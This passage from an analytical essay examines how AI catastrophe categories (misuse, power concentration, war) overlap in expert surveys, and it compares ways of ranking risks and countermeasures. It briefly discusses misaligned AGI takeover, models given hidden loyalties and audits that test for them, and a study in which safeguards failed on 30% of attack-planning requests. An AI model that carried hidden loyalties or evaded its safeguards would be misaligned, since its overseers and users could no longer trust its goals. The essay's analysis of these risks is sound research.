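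Some of these harms are distinct, since a drone and a false rumour can kill different people. But the total harm from the war includes the damage done by the drones. If the experts used the same reasoning for their probabilities as in their comments, a future war could raise the figures for three or four risks at once.

The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for war. It includes attacks by terrorists and criminals, which aren't war, and it may leave out wars the experts had in mind when they rated other risks.

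### Are the categories meant to overlap?

Saeri and colleagues give two different answers on whether their 24 risk categories overlap. In their supplementary notes, they write that the categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. In a note to the main text, they write that the weapons and cyberattacks category and the dangerous capabilities category "overlap in practice", and that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Both statements can be true if the design didn't fully separate the categories.

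The definitions make this overlap hard to avoid. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that may cause mass harm, explicitly including harm caused by malicious people. An expert who followed both definitions carefully would count an AI-designed pathogen under each.

Some experts also traced catastrophes back to early causes. One raised their scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that many severe scenarios begin with competitors who cut corners on safety. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, far above the average of about 14%, because weak governance leads to races and unsafe deployment. But the definition of weapons and cyberattacks covers the attack itself, which comes near the end of the causal chain. Suppose regulators fail to act, two companies race, one releases an untested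 model, and terrorists use it to make a pathogen. The resulting catastrophe could count in full under each of governance failure, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The choice of top concerns had a similar problem. One expert said their three choices were most worrying in combination. In their example, a few AI companies gain power from the data they hold and sell that data to a government, which uses it for surveillance. This single causal chain could account for more than one of the expert's choices.

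The study doesn't double-count, because Saeri and colleagues never add the figures together. Eighteen risks have at least a 10% chance each in the study, but Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from this that some catastrophe is very likely. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A reader who added up the figures anyway would count a catastrophe more than once wherever categories share it.

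### How likely is at least one of the three?

The chance that at least one of the three categories in the table will produce a catastrophe by September 2030 depends on how the categories are related.

If they are fully nested, every catastrophe from power centralisation or competitive dynamics happens in a future that also has one from weapons or cyberattacks. The smaller figures then add nothing, and the answer is 21.0%. If the categories are mutually exclusive, no future contains a catastrophe from more than one of them, and the answer is the sum:

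$$21.0\% + 18.0\% + 16.6\% = 55.6\%.$$

If they are independent, knowing that one has produced a catastrophe says nothing about the others. One then multiplies the chances that each will *not* produce a catastrophe and subtracts the result from 1:

$$1 - (0.790 \times 0.820 \times 0.834) \approx 0.46.$$

With pragmatic mitigations, the same calculations give 12%, about 27% and 30%.

The published figures are compatible with all three answers because each describes one category without saying how often it coincides with the others. Many intermediate patterns fit too. Imagine that weapons and competition both produce a catastrophe in 12% of futures, weapons and power in 6%, and power and competition in 5%, and that 4% of futures are in all three of these groups. The three published figures stay exactly the same, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

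$$55.6 - 12 - 6 - 5 + 4 = 36.6\%.$$

The range from 21.0% to 55.6% is almost 35 percentage points wide, while the widest interval in the table spans less than 13. A few questions about overlap would therefore reveal more about the total risk than more precise estimates for each category would.

If the catastrophes are correlated, as Saeri and colleagues expect, the answer is probably below 46%. Many of the causal links in earlier sections would tend to produce such a correlation. A race between states may lead them to build dangerous weapons, and an attack may help a government take more power. But one risk can also reduce another, for example if a government with unchecked power keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists.

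The figures can be added only if a catastrophe in one category always rules out catastrophes in the others. Giving every catastrophe only one label wouldn't ensure this, so it wouldn't make the answer 55.6%. For example, terrorists could kill two million people in 2027 and an unrelated dictatorship could become permanent in 2029. Both would happen in the same five years, under different labels.

This can't be true of the full list of 24. The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%, so the sum is at least

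$$18 \times 10\% + 6 \times 5\% = 210\%.$$

The figures add up to more than 100%, so if they are consistent with one another, some futures must contain catastrophes from several categories. If all 24 categories were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89%, even at these minimum figures. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The study's data are therefore compatible with a catastrophe by 2030 being either nearly certain or fairly unlikely.

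Researchers could narrow the range by asking the experts what share of the futures in which power centralisation causes a catastrophe also include a catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks. If the answer were half, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of these categories would be 21 + 18 − 9 = 30%. Researchers could also ask directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind, so that experts wouldn't have to decide which category it belongs to.

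### Much smaller probabilities

The experts' figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

The survey compares its results with those of forecasting tournaments such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023. The tournaments' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the difference from the survey's estimates could come from how catastrophe was defined. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set the threshold at roughly 800 million deaths, while the survey set it at one million deaths or $100 billion. These forecasts therefore don't show that the experts were wrong.

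Suppose all three figures in the table were ten times too high. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 2.1% if the categories were fully nested, 5.46% if they were independent and 5.56% if they were mutually exclusive. Adding the figures would barely overstate the chance for independent catastrophes, because two would hardly ever happen in the same five years. But if the experts had counted the same catastrophes under all three headings, the sum would still be more than two and a half times the true chance.

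## Should the three categories be kept, merged or replaced?

Better survey questions would show how far misuse, power concentration and war overlap, but would leave the categories as they are. One could also merge the three, or rank something else, such as outcomes, shared causes or protective measures. People who rank more familiar hazards, such as hurricanes and oil spills, have faced the same choice.

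### Criteria for a set of categories

Any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) point out in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that this requires value choices, which can affect the resulting ranking in important ways. They expect most organisations to find it useful to begin by grouping hazards by initiating event, or by what they release into the environment, and then adjust the categories. For AI, an initiating event might be a terrorist's first request to a model or a president's order to a drone force. Grouping by initiating event is close to the first-cause rule and has the same weakness, which is that people disagree about where a causal chain begins.

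Morgan and colleagues also recommend trying several ways of categorising and borrowing from each. They think repeating a whole ranking with different categories could be useful, but doubt that government agencies would have the resources or patience. A ranking built from detailed scenarios is easier to repeat, because researchers can re-sort the same scenarios without asking the experts again.

*Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) compares ten hazards that concern the US Department of Homeland Security, from tornadoes to nuclear terrorism. Lundberg and Willis write that no way of categorising risks is universally correct, and that the categories should match the purpose of the ranking and the structure of the organisation using it. The department sorts risks by city in one programme, by economic sector in another and by hazard in a third. They also write that a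 set of risks should be logically consistent, administratively comparable, equitable, and comparable in view of people's cognitive limits and biases.

Misuse, power concentration and war are not a very consistent set of categories, since misuse is an act, power concentration is a condition and war is a process. They are more useful for administration, because each danger has institutions that could take charge of much of the work. Police and health agencies deal with terrorists, courts and legislatures restrain rulers, and foreign ministries negotiate with rivals.

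A broad heading can create inequity by hiding harm to a particular group. If "misuse" makes readers think only of terrorists, people who work on misuse may give little attention to a minority living under AI surveillance. People who work on power concentration may also give that minority little attention if they are mainly worried about coups. Three headings are easy to remember, but rankings that use them may still be biased. People may rank a plague above the slow weakening of a parliament only because a plague is easier to picture.

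### Keeping the three

The best reason to keep the categories is that people have to think about the dangers in different ways. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as

$$\text{attempt rate} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{severity}.$$

This suits an attacker who either succeeds or fails, but not a war, where each side's next move depends on what the other has just done. Kempkey and colleagues use different formulas for war. The approach suits power concentration even less, because a company can come to dominate an economy without attempting to.

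Different threat models call for different expertise. A microbiologist can judge whether a terrorist's pathogen would spread, but has no special insight into whether generals would obey an illegal order. Merging the categories would not give anyone the expertise to answer all of these questions.

Overlap is also less of a problem if a scenario can have more than one label, just as a library catalogue can list a history of the Spanish Civil War under both war and dictatorship. An author needs exclusive categories to produce figures that add up, but not to help readers find every scenario that involves a war.

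The main drawback of keeping the categories is that nobody may take responsibility for the links between them. Suppose one foundation funds biosecurity and another funds democratic institutions. The first won't pay lawyers to challenge emergency powers after an attack, and the second may see attacks as the first's responsibility. The path from an attack to dictatorship then gets less attention than either attacks or dictatorship. The foundations could fix this by jointly funding work on the links, without changing the categories.

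### Merging them

If AI reliably obeys people, then misuse, power grabs and wars all result from human choices about how to use it, so one could group them under a single heading, such as "human use of obedient AI". This would remove double counting among the three, since an attack that leads to a dictatorship and then a war would count only once. It would also help someone deciding whether to work on alignment or on the dangers that remain even if AI obeys.

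*Against racing to AGI* gives an argument that such a person should consider. It lists five risks that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- misaligned AGI takes over;
- people use aligned AGI to dominate the world for malevolent ends;
- a state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- a series of smaller disruptions caused by AI ends in the collapse of society;
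- people gradually hand power to AI systems that each do what they are told, until nobody controls the result.

Technical alignment alone would eliminate only the first. The others also require social solutions, such as an agreement between the United States and China that gives the loser of a race no reason to attack. Negotiations and legislation take time, and a race to AGI would leave less time for them.

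*Against racing to AGI* calls these risks independent, meaning that they rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. This is plausible for most of them but not for world domination and preventive war. Domination requires AGI to give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, and preventive war requires governments to believe that it will. Good evidence against such an advantage would make domination less likely, and preventive war too if governments accepted the evidence. The paper later gives some reasons to doubt the advantage, for instance that a country might need AI many steps ahead of its rival's, and that the rival could steal its models before it got that far.

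A footnote also allows that the risks may be anti-correlated. Learning that a takeover by misaligned AGI isn't realistic, for example, may make catastrophic misuse more likely. In that case the risks aren't independent in the statistical sense. But this doesn't damage the claim that several risks are worse than one. If each of the five had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 22.6\%$$

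if they were statistically independent, and 25% if no two could happen together. Only a large positive correlation would spoil the argument, because five risks that always happened together would have a combined chance of just 5%.

Anti-correlation matters more for the value of alignment. If alignment removed the first risk and left the rest unchanged, the total would fall from 22.6% to 18.5%. But people who want to dominate the world may be more willing to try if they can trust their AI. If this raised the chance of misuse from 5% to 8%, the total would be

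$$1 - 0.92 \times 0.95^3 \approx 21.1\%.$$

Solving alignment would then have reduced the chance of catastrophe by only 1.5 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone choosing between work on alignment and work on everything else needs to know how the two kinds of risk interact, as well as how large each is.

A merged category would be too coarse for most other decisions. Keeping AI from the public, for example, may stop a terrorist but also strengthen a president, and a merged category would hide that trade-off. It would also probably rank above any narrower category because it covers more. Some of the risks in it would fit badly. If two automated defence systems misread each other and started a war, nobody would have chosen that war, even though people chose to install the systems.

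### Ranking outcomes

Another option is to rank outcomes for people, whatever their cause. An author could estimate the chances of mass death, lasting loss of political freedom and economic collapse. This is more consistent, and nobody has to decide whether a coup is misuse.

Lundberg and Willis kept hazards as their categories but described each by 17 attributes, including average deaths per year, deaths in the worst single event, economic damage, displaced households and disruption of government services. They warn that comparing hazards only by expected casualties would understate the danger of cyberattacks. Ranking AI dangers by deaths alone would likewise understate the danger of a dictatorship that took power without killing anyone.

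Outcomes still overlap, since one war could bring mass death, dictatorship and economic collapse. Authors also have to decide how many of the later consequences to count. Lundberg and Willis found that some estimates of the economic damage from the attacks of September 2001 included two later wars, which cost far more than the attacks. Other authors expected a mature market economy to adapt and so reduce the losses from a disaster. Whether terrorism ranks above hurricanes may depend on which approach an author takes.

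Even for these familiar hazards, the lowest and highest estimates of an attribute sometimes differed by a factor of 100 or 1,000, so Lundberg and Willis rounded their figures to one significant digit. AI dangers are much less familiar, so a ranking that separates them by tenths of a percentage point is hard to take seriously, whether it ranks outcomes or causes.

A list of outcomes is also of limited use for preventing them, because it doesn't show what would cause them. A government told that its country has a 3% chance of losing its democracy would still need to find out whether the threat is most likely to come from a general, a company or a frightened public.

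### Ranking shared causes

Kempkey and colleagues look for causes that several dangers have in common. They note that research on AI and war has focused almost entirely on great powers, with much less attention to smaller wars, including civil wars and proxy wars. They ask whether the catastrophic risk from smaller wars might be within a factor of ten of the risk from great power war. They don't estimate the risk from great power war, so they can't answer this directly, but they conclude that nobody should assume the gap is large.

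Their first model describes how a particular small war could grow. It multiplies how often such wars occur by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this puts them on course for a direct clash, and the chance that attempts to calm things down fail. Suppose there is one suitable war a year and the three chances are 30%, 10% and 10%. Then

$$1 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.003,$$

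or about one great power war every 333 years.

None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was still high and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. Between 1977 and 1984, for example, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms. Leaders then usually had hours to decide what to do, whereas autonomous weapons could escalate a clash in seconds. The Cold War record may therefore not carry over to AI-enabled wars, but this difference in speed doesn't show that the superpowers avoided war by luck. Kempkey and colleagues also grant that AI could improve early warning, and that great powers often use proxies to avoid fighting each other. They are more confident that the risk will rise than that the increase will be large.

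The second model covers small wars that make the world more dangerous without growing themselves. It multiplies the normal rate of great power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and by a factor for the instability that small wars cause. A factor of 1 means they make no difference. The war in Ukraine could raise the factor by serving as a testing ground for military AI. One Ukrainian AI system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that small wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Whether this makes great power war more likely is much less clear, partly because cheap drones may help defenders more than attackers.

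Small wars could also make terrorism more dangerous by teaching skills that are hard to learn from a chatbot, such as how to use a weapon while somebody is trying to stop you. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, before the reported infiltration, so it can't have caused that rise. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the skills spreading so far are human ones, but they think it highly likely that such transfers will help more attacks succeed as AI advances. They also discuss loss of control over AI, which they consider the most speculative part of their study.

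Five variables appear in both war models:

- **Information quality.** Faked videos and messages make it harder to negotiate in a crisis and erode trust between crises.
- **Time to decide.** Faster weapons leave less room for human judgement.
- **Threat perception.** Great powers that feel threatened by a small war are more likely to intervene in it.
- **Capability diffusion.** AI-enabled weapons spread to armed groups and rival states.
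- **Norm erosion.** States become more willing to use force or to arm groups they once shunned.

Capability diffusion is the only one of these variables that the study also explicitly connects to terrorism. The study argues that, other things being equal, these variables should be the highest priorities for research and action, because changing one affects several pathways at once. Norm erosion, for instance, makes great powers more likely both to join a small war and to clash once they have joined. If it raised each chance by a fifth, the first model's result would rise by 44%, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

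This is a good reason to study the variables, but a weaker reason to spend most of the money on them. A variable that affects five pathways may be almost impossible to change, and the study leaves tractability for later work. A shared variable can also affect two dangers in opposite ways. The spread of AI capabilities helps terrorists, but it also stops a small group from being the only one with powerful AI. The study has no pathway that ends in power concentration, so counting its pathways may overstate the harm from spreading capabilities.

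Ranking causes doesn't end double counting either. Kempkey and colleagues assess their pathways separately and warn that this understates the total risk where pathways reinforce each other and overstates it where they share a driver. Capability diffusion appears in the estimates for both great power war and terrorism, so treating these as independent risks counts one trend twice. Kempkey and colleagues don't try to work out which error is larger.

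A common driver can also make several estimates wrong together. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI-guided drones spread widely. If they do, the chance of catastrophic terrorism is 10% and the chance of great power war is 5%. If they don't, the chances are 2% and 1%. The overall chances are then

$$\text{terrorism: } 0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 2\% = 5.2\%,$$

$$\text{war: } 0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 1\% = 2.6\%.$$

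If the chance that the drones spread is really 10%, these figures fall to 2.8% and 1.4%. A reader who saw a terrorism expert and a war expert both report high figures might take them as independent evidence of danger, when both depend on the same forecast about drones.

### When reducing one danger increases another

Power concentration, like diffusion, could push the dangers in different directions. According to 80,000 Hours, it could end great power war and make terrorism harder. A sole developer would also have no competitors pressing it to neglect safety. Rulers certain to stay in power forever would have less reason to silence critics or torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

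These benefits arrive only after somebody has won. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to get there could drastically raise the stakes of competition and make powerful actors more willing to take risks to avoid losing. Even warning about power concentration could have this effect, because if everyone believes that everyone else is trying to seize power, some may try to seize it first.

Suppose the struggle brings a 10% chance of great power war, after which the winner prevents all such wars. If the chance were otherwise 0.5% a year, the accumulated risk would take about 21 years to reach 10%. The peace could last for centuries, so someone who cared only about war might accept the struggle. But that peace would depend on the goodwill of rulers nobody could remove, and the winner's dominance might not last. Diplomacy might also reduce the yearly risk without such a struggle. 80,000 Hours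 thinks some combination of regulation, international coordination and technical work could manage the other dangers without a dictatorship, and is unsure whether power concentration would reduce them on balance.

### Four measures and three dangers

Another option is to rank measures by how they would affect all three dangers. In the table, "argued" means that the effect rests on reasoning alone. "Partly evidenced" means that an experiment or a past case supports one step of the reasoning, not that anyone has tested the measure's effect on catastrophes.

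| Measure | Misuse | Power concentration | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national AI project | Harder for terrorists, easier for officials (argued) | Increases it (partly evidenced) | More likely if rivals fear dominance (argued) |
| Restricted model access | Harder for the public (partly evidenced) | Increases it (argued) | More likely if it widens the gap between states (argued) |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Harder for insiders, little effect on terrorists (argued) | Reduces it (argued) | Slightly less likely (argued) |
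| Wide sharing of safeguarded models | Depends on the safeguards (partly evidenced) | Reduces it (argued) | Smaller gap between states, but better-armed small groups (partly evidenced) |

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A single national project might be easier to guard than several companies, and it would end the race between them. But the people in charge could misuse the AI, and secrecy would make the misuse harder to notice. In the Apex AI scenario from 80,000 Hours, a council controls all American AI development, and the company holds three of its nine seats. The atomic bomb is partial evidence that such a project could concentrate power, since presidents kept control of the weapons long after the wartime emergency. Secrecy would also worsen the commitment problem between rival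 states.

Restricting access to AI models helps against terrorists only if the models would otherwise give them something useful. A RAND experiment published in January 2024 found that language models made no statistically significant difference to plans for a biological attack. A RAND study from December 2025 found that newer models could successfully guide users through technical steps in developing biological weapons. The two studies used different methods, so better models may not fully explain the different results. Restrictions may do less against states. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 would stop even the best-resourced governments. A foreign intelligence agency could therefore have a copy of a model that the country's own citizens and universities cannot use.

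80,000 Hours expects audits for hidden loyalties to make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with an AI's goals, and considers the audits hard for power-seekers to exploit. They might slightly reduce the risk of war by finding military AI that secretly served a foreign government. But they wouldn't help against a president whom the army's AI openly obeys, because there would be no hidden loyalty to find. An audit is also of little use if nobody can act on it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that evaluating risks loses much of its value when a developer can't stop, and that developers are less likely to be able to stop in a race. A government that feared losing a war next month might deploy a system even if an audit had flagged it as suspicious.

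**Wide sharing.** 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors, when it isn't. More people could then use AI for defence, and no one group would be far ahead. But wide sharing is safe only if the safeguards work. In summer 2023, Weimann and colleagues made 2,250 attempts to get harmful material from AI models on five platforms. Requests about planning attacks got relevant answers 30% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows that companies can release models whose safeguards often fail. Wide sharing could also raise or lower the risk of war. States with similar AI have less reason to fear each other, but armed groups would also gain from AI that helped them plan or coordinate. Armed drones have already spread from states to such groups.

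Audits look like the safest of the four measures, since they don't obviously make any of the three dangers worse. But they may also do the least about terrorism and ordinary rivalry between states. The other measures could have larger benefits, but anyone recommending them would have to be confident about the side effects.

### Does ranking measures avoid the problem?

If funders rank preventive measures instead of risks, they don't have to assign each catastrophe to one category. For example, if audits would prevent a coup that led to a civil war, a funder can count that benefit without deciding whether to call the catastrophe misuse, power concentration or war.

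A funder who estimates the effect on each danger separately and adds the estimates will again count some catastrophes more than once. In the invented futures, 10 catastrophes began with state misuse, became power grabs and ended in war. If audits prevented all 10 and did nothing else, experts on each danger could truthfully report 10 fewer catastrophes, and adding across the row would give 30. A funder should ask for the total number prevented and use the separate figures only to see which dangers rise or fall.

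Estimating that total requires a view of how the dangers cause each other, including whether a harm prevented in one way would happen in another. Suppose an analyst thinks terrorist attacks often lead to dictatorship. For that analyst, restricting access also prevents some dictatorships, which may outweigh the danger of giving developers more power. An analyst who thinks attacks rarely lead to dictatorship will mainly see the danger from developers. The two may therefore recommend different policies even if they agree about how likely terrorist attacks are.

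The value of one measure can also depend on another. Sharing a model widely could be disastrous if it had a hidden loyalty, since hospitals, newspapers and ministries would all be using a model with that loyalty at once. With reliable audits, sharing might be among the best of the four measures. Ranking each measure by itself could put sharing near the bottom, even though audits and sharing together might be better than any other pair.

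Some estimates of effects are easier to test than estimates of catastrophes. Researchers can deliberately give models hidden loyalties and see whether auditors find them. If the auditors find 18 out of 20 loyalties, that is some evidence of how well audits work, but it doesn't show how many people would attempt a coup using such a model or whether they would hide the loyalty better than the researchers did. Nobody can run a similar test of how often power concentration leads to war.

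The three categories are still useful for ranking measures. A funder told only that restricting access would prevent a net five catastrophes wouldn't know whether it would prevent five attacks and do no harm, or prevent 25 attacks and enable 20 dictatorships. In the second case, it might be worth paying for courts or inspectors to watch whoever keeps the access. The categories work well as a checklist of possible effects, and one catastrophe can appear under all three as long as it adds only one to the total.
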